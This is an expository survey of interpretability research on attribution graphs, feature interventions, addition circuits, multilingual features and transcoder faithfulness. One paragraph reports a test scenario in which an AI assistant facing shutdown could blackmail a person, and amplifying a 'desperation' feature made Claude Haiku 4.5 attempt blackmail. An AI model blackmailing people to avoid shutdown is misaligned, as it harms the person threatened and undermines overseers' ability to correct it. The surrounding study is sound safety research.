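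3. Hold the MLP outputs in that range at these values, and let the MLP blocks after the range recompute. Keep the attention patterns frozen throughout.

If a feature has activation a and output direction d(ℓ) at layer ℓ, and the researchers multiply its activation by M, the MLP output y(ℓ) becomes

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ)

Adding the change at each layer while the model runs could count its effect twice, though it would be simpler. The change at layer 2 may already alter the output of the MLP block at layer 3, and the researchers would then add the feature's layer 3 contribution as well.

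Holding the MLP outputs fixed avoids double counting, but it also makes some results inevitable. Suppose the graph has an arrow of 4.0 from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature that reads the residual stream at the last patched layer. The arrow's value is the "Dallas" feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If the researchers multiply the activation by −2, the contribution changes from 4.0 to −8.0, and the input to the "Texas" feature has to fall by 12.0. No MLP block or attention head can change this result. The fall confirms the calculation behind the arrow, but it is not independent evidence about how the model works.

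In the layers after the patched ones, the effects of an intervention can differ from what the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues explain that mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect, or that a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model. They therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. In the Dallas experiment, the patching itself could partly or wholly guarantee the fall in the "Texas" features, depending on the layers involved, so the change from "Austin" to other state capitals is much better evidence.

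Ameisen and colleagues also had some freedom in how they ran the tests. They typically tried several layers as the end of the patched range and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the intervention has to compensate for the rest. The experiments show that a group of features can push the output in the predicted direction, but they do not measure how much of the normal output depends on those features.

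An alternative, iterative patching, also recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes knock-on effects there, but errors can accumulate as the transcoder repeatedly converts activations into features and back. The researchers preferred constrained patching for testing arrows because it changes fewer things at once.

### Replacing Texas with California

If the answer depends on an intermediate "Texas" step, replacing "Texas" with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. To find features for another state, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The diagram had the same form, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

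They repeated the experiment with features from four other prompts. In each case they set the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal activation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| City in the other prompt | Features added | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
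| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The three places that are not US states needed an intervention four times as strong. The researchers suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on the Dallas prompt.

The swaps are more convincing than the inhibition experiments because they produce a specific new answer. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output "Sacramento". The swaps also give some evidence about other inputs, since features found on the Oakland prompt work when transferred to the Dallas prompt. The later steps evidently accept different places and return the matching capitals.

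The swap shows that the two-step path can override the shortcut when researchers push the "Texas" features below zero and amplify the "California" features. The shortcut was still available because the "Dallas" features remained active. The swap does not show how much each path contributes on the unmodified prompt, where the two-step path might account for most of the answer or for a much smaller part.

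The experiment also works in Gemma 2 2B. In their paper on the circuit-tracer library, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found "Texas" and "California" features in this model. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4, set the "California" features to 10 times their original value, and restricted the intervention to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The output shifted as expected, but less decisively than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, despite the stronger intervention.

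### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested attribution graphs systematically, because a few successful examples cannot show how reliable the graphs are in general. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted the change best, followed by its direct arrow to the output and then its activation. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep.

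They then tested effects between features. For each pair, they compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with how much the later feature actually changed when they ablated the earlier one. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 means both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which pairs interact strongly.

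There are two reasons for caution about the 0.72. The comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graph correctly shows one feature exciting or suppressing another. The tests also used constrained patching over three layers, beginning with the one where the ablated feature reads, so some direct effects between nearby features were nearly guaranteed.

The most demanding test compared whole patterns of activity. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its local replacement, then compared the changes that followed in later layers. If o is the change in the original and r the change in the replacement, they measured

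cosine similarity = (r · o) / (‖r‖ × ‖o‖)

normalised error = ‖r − o‖² / ‖o‖²

Cosine similarity measures only how closely the directions of the two changes match, while normalised error also depends on their sizes. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. For comparison, two changes of equal size that are 37° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a normalised error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

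The agreement worsened with each further layer. The direction drifted gradually, but the size of the change could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. Per-layer transcoders had comparable cosine similarities. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the intervention, but it grew slightly faster over later layers.

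This matters for the Dallas diagram because a change to the "Dallas" features has to pass through many layers before it reaches the output. The test used 18L, the 18-layer research model, so its figures may not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Haiku's transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error, so there is no reason to expect better agreement in Haiku.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. One difference is that the case studies rely on less exact predictions. Researchers usually change a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes or the output move in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues write that, ideally, one could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

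An addition problem shows how predictions can fail in the details. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. The diagram has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 98. Adding 9 to 9 would produce that last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. Both results are consistent with separate paths, but the second contradicts this explanation of the new digit.

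### Success on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, not a measured success rate. They published cases that had worked and describe them as a biased sample. The interventions can make the Dallas diagram credible, but they cannot show that a graph for a new prompt is likely to be equally clear.

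A failure to find a feature is also hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, researchers found that features for the final word of a rhyming couplet were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

The researchers did not measure whether the Dallas diagram is sufficient to produce the answer, nor did they measure this for their other drawn diagrams. The inhibition and swap experiments do not test sufficiency because they left the rest of the model in place. The handmade diagram for the same prompt in Gemma 2 2B has a replacement score of 0.30, which gives some idea of how far the Dallas diagram might fall short.

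### Checking the method against a known circuit

On most prompts, nobody knows the model's mechanism in advance, so there is nothing to compare a graph with. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied an exception, the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also studied. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and made an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers selected the features with the strongest arrows to the ten most likely outputs, then calculated how each feature affected every possible final year for about 100 starting years.

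They found relevant features, but these did not match the known neurons closely:

- The feature with the strongest arrow to "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote "62" even when the range began in 1790.
- Another feature affected the output only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and promoted final years between about 10 and 30.
- A third had an effect only when the starting year was 1711.
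- One fairly influential feature worked against the task. It was active only for starting years below 1727 and promoted small numbers over large ones.
- Other features promoted even numbers or multiples of 5, with no obvious connection to the task.

The evidence is mixed on whether the feature with the strongest arrow to "18" compares years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before later years in passages full of dates, which fits that role. But its direct effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year. Goodfire suggests that features may produce the comparison together even if none does so alone. The method also came from work on neurons and may be less suitable for features that write to several layers.

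The graph therefore contains parts that matter for the first claim, but it gives little support to the sixth. A feature that responds only to 1711 cannot explain how the model handles 1737. The researchers point out that selecting features from many prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit. They also studied only features at the final token, and measured direct contributions to the output instead of intervening on the features. The results show that the transcoder represents the task differently from the known neurons, but not which description better predicts the model's behaviour.

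### Which active features affect the answer

A feature can be active and have a fitting label without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features in similar middle layers are active on the same token. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect.

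The researchers, Goel, Kauvar and Turner, could tell the features apart by looking at what each connects to in later layers. They ranked these connections by a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution). For features i and j with activations aᵢ and aⱼ, and a fixed weight V from i to j,

TWERA = V × average(aᵢ × aⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

TWERA uses averages over many texts. A large fixed weight between two features has no effect in practice if they are never active together, and their TWERA is then zero. The measure covers only connections through the residual stream at the same token, not those through attention heads.

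The ineffective "green" feature fed into features for hexadecimal colour codes, the numbers that web pages use to specify colours. The effective one fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". These connections suggested that the ineffective feature would matter on a prompt about colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hexadecimal value of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

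For a broader test, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to have this effect. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average:

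| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts that activate a feature, which researchers commonly use to label it, barely improved on guessing. Connections helped more than promoted tokens, but even with all the information the score remained far from 0. Ten groups is also a small sample, and they were chosen because their features are hard to distinguish. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

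The researchers applied the same idea to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could use evidence of an affair to blackmail the person responsible. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the desperation features connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Amplifying that one feature made the model attempt blackmail, but amplifying any of the others did not.

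## Following the same features across prompts, languages and tasks

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the transcoder used to build it works on any text. Researchers can therefore take a feature from one graph, find other texts where it is active, and test whether it has the same effect there. Addition is a good place to start because there are few enough two-digit sums to test them all.

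### Addition, from one sum to 10,000

As described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues label the main features as follows, where an underscore stands for any digit and a tilde means "approximately":

| Path | Number to add | Lookup | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | _9 | _6 + _9 | _5 |
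| Size | ~57 | ~36 + ~60 | ~92 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two partial results determine the answer. *Circuit Tracing* also identifies a path of intermediate precision. When the researchers inhibited the last-digit features for either number, the later last-digit features weakened, while the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly unchanged. Inhibiting the features for either number's approximate size weakened the features for the size of the sum and left the later last-digit features mostly unchanged.

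The researchers call the features in the third column lookup table features, because each stores an entry from an addition table. The model needs them because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its inputs, so if the numbers a and b arrive separately, it has the form p(a) + q(b). Suppose one feature were active whenever the answer is 5, including on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The two pre-activations add up to

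[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. An intermediate layer of lookup features avoids this problem.

To see how each feature responds to other addition problems, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activation at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a square grid, called an operand plot, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The plot shows every pair of numbers in this range that activates the feature. A feature that responds to one particular sum produces a diagonal line. A feature that responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 produces 100 evenly spaced points.

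The plots show a more general version of the diagram for 36 + 59. Some features detect a number to add, lookup features combine properties of the two numbers, and sum features respond to properties of the answer. Almost no features represent the full answer until the very last layers. The interventions were only on 36 + 59, so the evidence for the other sums is limited to when the features are active and how they connect.

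The same features also appeared when the researchers put the question in words and asked for a one-word answer. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in schools. This explanation did not match the paths in the graph.

### Lookup features in tables and citations

When Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text that activated the _6 + _9 feature, they found many passages that don't look like arithmetic problems:

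- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period begins at minute 6. The earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.
- In a financial table, the monthly cost rises by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820. The first two digits go from 26 to 35, as in 26 + 9.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995.

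In the attribution graph for the citation, the researchers recognised five features from the plain addition graphs. These features combined with two groups of features about the journal. One group responds to journals founded around 1960, and the other to journals founded in years ending in 0.

They then inhibited the lookup feature, which had only a weak direct effect on the output but changed the later sum features enough to alter the prediction. When they replaced the _6 + _9 feature with the _9 + _9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model takes the last digit from 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the feature has the same function in a citation as in a sum, because the intervention produced the expected digit rather than just any wrong answer.

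The evidence for the tables is weaker, because Lindsey and colleagues report an intervention only for the citation. They also found these passages by looking at where the feature was active, which shows how varied its uses are but not how often the model relies on it for addition. The shared features also don't explain how the model recognises that a list of journal articles calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add, which Lindsey and colleagues leave open.

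A lookup feature can have two competing uses in the same prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum, but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, promote the second use. A researcher who knew the lookup feature only from plain sums would correctly predict that it is active here, but would expect the model to answer 9.

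### Virtual weights and interference

Researchers can also study connections between features without choosing a prompt. As with the 2024 transcoders, the direct connection between two features at the same token has a fixed weight. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features write to several layers, this virtual weight is

V = (d(s) + d(s+1) + … + d(t−1)) · e

where s and t are the layers of the source and target features, d(ℓ) is the source's output direction for layer ℓ, and e is the target's input direction.

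If we compute the virtual weight between every pair of features, most of the results are misleading. Superposition makes the directions of features overlap, so two features can have a large virtual weight even if no text ever activates both. *Circuit Tracing* also calls this interference. For a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest virtual weights were to features with no clear connection to games.

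One remedy is to consider only features active in a narrow domain. For addition, the researchers kept those active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Their interactive map of 18L covers 2,931 such features.

The other remedy uses data on which features are active together. The simplest version multiplies the virtual weight V by the source's average activation, counting that activation as zero wherever the target is inactive. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the researchers prefer TWERA, which gives more weight to texts that strongly activate the target. The "green" experiments used this measure. Suppose the target's activation is 1 on one text and 3 on another, and the source's is 0 on the first and 4 on the second.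 The source's weighted average is (1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) = 3. If V is 0.2, TWERA is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

These invented cases show how the correction can help or mislead:

| Virtual weight | Weighted average of the source | TWERA | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0, because the two are never active together | 0 | The correction removes interference |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | It keeps a connection the model uses |
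| 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 | It makes a tiny weight look important |
| −0.8 | 0, because the source keeps the target inactive | 0 | It misses real inhibition |

The last case is the most serious. If one feature reliably keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so TWERA treats their connection like interference. It would therefore miss the strongest cases of suppression, such as when features for a familiar person keep the "can't answer" features inactive.

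With TWERA, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But many connections with high scores had extremely small virtual weights, so the ranking depended heavily on which features were active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that this makes the measure depend on the dataset. The same connection could score differently on sports reports than on computer code.

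Neither remedy covers influences that pass through attention heads. In addition problems, the two numbers are at earlier tokens than the equals sign, so attention has to bring them there before the lookup features can use them. *Circuit Tracing* reports some success beyond addition. One example is a general feature for harmful requests, which receives input from features for particular kinds of harm. However, the paper reports that most connections of this kind are hard to understand.

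### Combining graphs from several prompts

Attribution graphs include the influences that pass through attention, so another approach is to compute graphs for several prompts and look for features that recur. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for different wordings of the same fact. Since the words are in different positions, it adds up each feature's scores over all the tokens of a prompt. It discards features whose effect changes sign between wordings, then combines the scores from m prompts with a power mean:

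combined score = ((score₁^ρ + … + scoreₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ affects which features count as important. Suppose one feature scores 4 on both of two wordings, while another scores 8 on one and 0 on the other. Their ordinary averages are both 4. The first feature still gets 4 with ρ = ½ or ρ = 2, but the second feature's score changes. With ρ = ½, it gets only 2, which favours features that recur. With ρ = 2, it gets about 5.7, which favours features with a strong effect on a single wording.

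*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs of what drives a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept such as toxicity or sentiment in the model's activations. It uses 100 prompts per concept. The graphs varied considerably from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random features. The paper presents this as evidence of a common core. Random features are a weak baseline, though, because most features are inactive on most text. For toxicity and sentiment, most of the recurring features respond to particular words.

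### Opposites of "small" in three languages

Translating a prompt changes every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a harder test of whether features carry over. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three diagrams have the same structure. Features for smallness and antonyms lead to features that promote the idea of "large" in any language. Separate features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and help select the right word.

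The researchers counted 27 features in the parts of the diagrams they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in every language but matter too little in one to survive pruning, so the drawn diagrams look more alike than the graphs they came from.

Three swaps tested whether the model handles the operation, the word and the language separately:

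| What the researchers replaced | Source of the new features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym features with synonym features | An English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" features with "hot" features | An English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language features with those of another language | A prompt in that language | The same answer in the new language |

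The first two swaps are the more informative because features found in English also worked in French and Chinese. This is stronger evidence than the count of active features because it shows that later steps can use these features in each language. However, the synonym swap required unnaturally strong activation. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the original synonym prompt, and the answer changed only at about four times that level. The threshold was similar in all three languages.

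The diagram is also missing a central step. The antonym features seem to affect the answer mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show. The swaps confirm that these features matter in all three languages, but they don't reveal how the model gets from "small" to "large".

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the shared features are multilingual but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its translations, which depend more on language-specific features. The English quotation mark features also suppress other features that would make the word "large" less likely.

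### Layers, model size and training data

For a broader test, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between the features active in two language versions of a paragraph and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers and few at the beginning and end, where the model processes particular words.

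Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than the smaller model, 18L. The difference was especially clear for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which have no alphabet in common. Two models are not enough to establish a trend with size, since they may also differ in training data and transcoder quality.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the overlap in features between translations increases with the length of the text. One possible reason is that longer texts activate more features by accident. To check, the researchers compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. These preliminary results suggest that the model builds a fuller representation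 of the meaning as it reads. They also mean that a single figure for the overlap between two languages is hard to interpret without the length of the text.

Are the shared features a result of training mostly on English? Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained CLTs for these models and gave each feature a multilingual score:

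H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the feature's active texts that are in each of the five languages. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

In every mixture, the scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A model trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a model can develop shared features without English. A 4-layer model did not show the pattern, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as a sign that a model needs a minimum size. But they trained their 4-layer models on simple stories instead of web text, so size may not be the only reason.

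The score measures where a feature is active, but not what it does. Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on a small set of language features in the last layers, and could suppress one output language and substitute another. This result supports the view that features in the middle layers are shared across languages, while those near the output are language-specific.

### No single feature for saying "during"

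Features near the output can be specific even within one language. *Circuit Tracing* describes a test with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". Each "say during" feature the researchers found was active on only some of these prompts, and features in larger transcoders tended to be less general.

Each feature may represent something sensible, such as one kind of context in which "during" comes next, but features this narrow make diagrams hard to compare. If two diagrams each have a box labelled "say during" with different features inside, it is hard to tell whether the model used the same mechanism in both. Counting exact feature matches could underestimate what the prompts have in common, while counting matching labels could overestimate it. A smaller transcoder would have more general features but would capture less of the model's activity.

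*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a similar difference between layers. It compares graphs for five wordings of a question and for different entities, such as two US states. Features in early layers tended to recur across entities, while those in late layers were specific to one entity. Early features can recur here because the prompts share a language and much of their structure. In the translation tests, where the words changed, the early layers had little in common.

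### A sentence and a question about it

Hanna and Mueller found that when a model read a garden path sentence, it used features such as those for subjects and objects, but it did not reuse them to answer a question about the sentence. The questions tested whether the model had understood the completed sentence. For example, a model that understands "The boy fed the chicken smiled" should say that the boy smiled and did not feed the chicken.

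Pythia-70M scored exactly 50% on these questions, no better than guessing, so Hanna and Mueller studied Gemma 2 2B. It answered 83% correctly for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song was too long" and 71% for those like "After the politician signed the bill was…". The circuits for continuing the first type of sentence and for answering questions about it shared no features. For the second type, the overlap was 0.2%.

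Some difference between the circuits is expected, because one has to produce the next word of a sentence and the other "Yes" or "No". The circuits also included only features with large effects, and capturing Gemma's full behaviour on the sentences would have taken over 1,000 features. Hanna and Mueller therefore also strengthened the subject features and removed the object features, which should have favoured the correct reading, and then did the reverse. Neither intervention changed the accuracy of the answers much.

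The features that did matter for the answers had little to do with grammar. Many simply promoted "Yes" or "No". One of these responds to phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller cannot rule out that the model analyses the sentence again using features they missed.

### Features shared by tasks that use the prompt

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared four tasks in Gemma 2 2B that depend on information in the prompt:

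- **Copying.** A random sequence of words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- **Labelling.** Certain pairs of words go with a label, and the model has to recognise a pair among other words and give its label.
- **Rules.** The model has to complete a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- **Translation.** After several examples, the model has to translate a new word.

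The study also included a factual task, naming the country a city is in. It used three types of SAE, which differ in how they limit the number of active features. For each of the four in-context tasks, it kept only features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of examples and were similarly consistent across different sets of prompts. This left between 4 and 78 features per task.

Some features recurred in different tasks. The largest overlap across all SAE types was 0.40, between copying and labelling with TopK SAEs. Those two sets had 5 and 9 features, so they must have shared four. The largest overlap was 0.36 with Matryoshka SAEs and only 0.13 with ReLU SAEs, so the apparent amount of sharing depends on the type of SAE.

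Ablating the selected features together confirmed that they matter. These are the results for the TopK SAE, on examples the model normally gets right:

| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy | Accuracy with similar random features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65% | 96% |
| Labelling | 9 | 18% | 94% |
| Rules | 22 | 47% | 96% |
| Translation | 14 | 73% | 98% |

The experiment removed each task's whole set of features, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from features that several tasks share. The overlaps are also between pairs of tasks, so a feature shared by two may not appear in all four.

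None of the features selected for the four tasks appeared in the set for the factual task. This is less surprising given that Hoang and colleagues chose the factual features differently, by looking for a set that could transfer one city's country to another city. A feature for France would be useful in that set, but it could never pass the test used for the four tasks, which requires a feature to be active on 90% of all examples. Hoang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the selected features and do not claim that the SAE as a whole divides into two kinds of features.

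Even a shared feature may not have a fixed effect. When Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many contexts, the changes to the logits rarely pointed in a single direction. The changes varied most for features from tasks that use the prompt. This makes sense if a feature helps the model copy, since the word to copy is different each time.

### One country, several questions

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model can use the same representation to answer several questions. They used directions in the residual stream instead of transcoder features. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They could then measure how much of the "France"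 and "China" directions an activation contained and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes swapping France for China in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations, across a band of intermediate layers and at every token of questions about France. In the four questions reported, the answer about the capital became "Beijing", the language "Chinese", the continent "Asia" and the currency "Yuan". The same swap therefore worked for four different questions, whereas the Texas-to-California swap changed the state in a single question.

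Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit would have affected at most one answer. The experiment is good evidence of a shared representation, although an edit at every token could also change several separate copies if they lie along the same direction. It does not show a shared circuit, because it did not trace the steps from China to Beijing and from China to the yuan, which could use entirely different features.

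The method also worked much better for some concepts than for others. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may work with small numbers differently, or the directions for number words may not match the representations it uses to calculate. Features like _6 and ~57 in the addition diagram would fit the second explanation, though they come from a different model.

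A further experiment swapped languages instead of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. Continuing a passage also requires information about its language, so the model must get that information by some route the swap did not affect.

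## Whether learned features or neurons are the right parts

Attribution graphs describe a transcoder, which may reproduce the model's outputs through different steps. Some researchers have looked for cases where the transcoder's steps differ from the model's. Others have built circuits from the model's own neurons, or trained models to have small circuits.

The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, uses absolute values as a toy example of the problem. Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of any number x:

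abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a model's neurons follow a rule that works for any number, and a transcoder trained on only a few numbers learns a separate feature for each. The transcoder would give the right answer for those numbers, but its diagram would show a lookup table instead of the rule. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in *Circuit Tracing* that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's. They hope that training the CLT on broad data and requiring it to match the MLP outputs at every layer reduce this risk.

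### Copenhagen and Denmark

A CLT can also go wrong because one of its features can replace several layers of computation. In the Copenhagen example described earlier, this cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Much of the difference comes from amplification, in which later layers write the same information again. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and each head or MLP block divides it by its size before reading it, so information written early fades unless it is amplified. Per-layer transcoders need a new Copenhagen feature for each amplification step, whereas a single CLT feature in layer 1 can write to all the later layers.

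The shorter path is easier to read and less fragile. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the Copenhagen feature at just one layer, researchers can't trace the chain back any further.

However, the CLT graph also leaves out the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the per-layer graph. If the model works this way, suppressing "Denmark" in the middle layers should weaken "Copenhagen" in later ones, but a researcher would have no reason to expect this from the CLT graph. Merging would then have removed a step of the computation as well as duplicate Copenhagen features.

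### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the usual training method encourages CLTs to skip steps. They published it on the forum LessWrong in February and later presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference. Their main evidence is a tiny model whose weights they set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked.

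The model has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If c and d differ as well, the four values add up to 2 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the four values add up to 1 and i is 0.

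Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the model's activations perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer, which wrote the final answer directly. Four were for inputs on which the answer is yes, and four were for pairs that match. In the real model, cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer, but the CLT has no such connection.

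The reason is the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions. Suppose a feature writes to four layers, with an output direction of length 1 in each. The joined vector has a length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. For a strongly active feature, the penalty has already levelled off, so extra output directions add almost nothing to it. The CLT therefore incurs a smaller penalty when an early feature writes the results of later steps than when more features activate in the later layers.

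Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for a language model's inputs, so they tested two predictions on real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely output on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with a CLT, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders.

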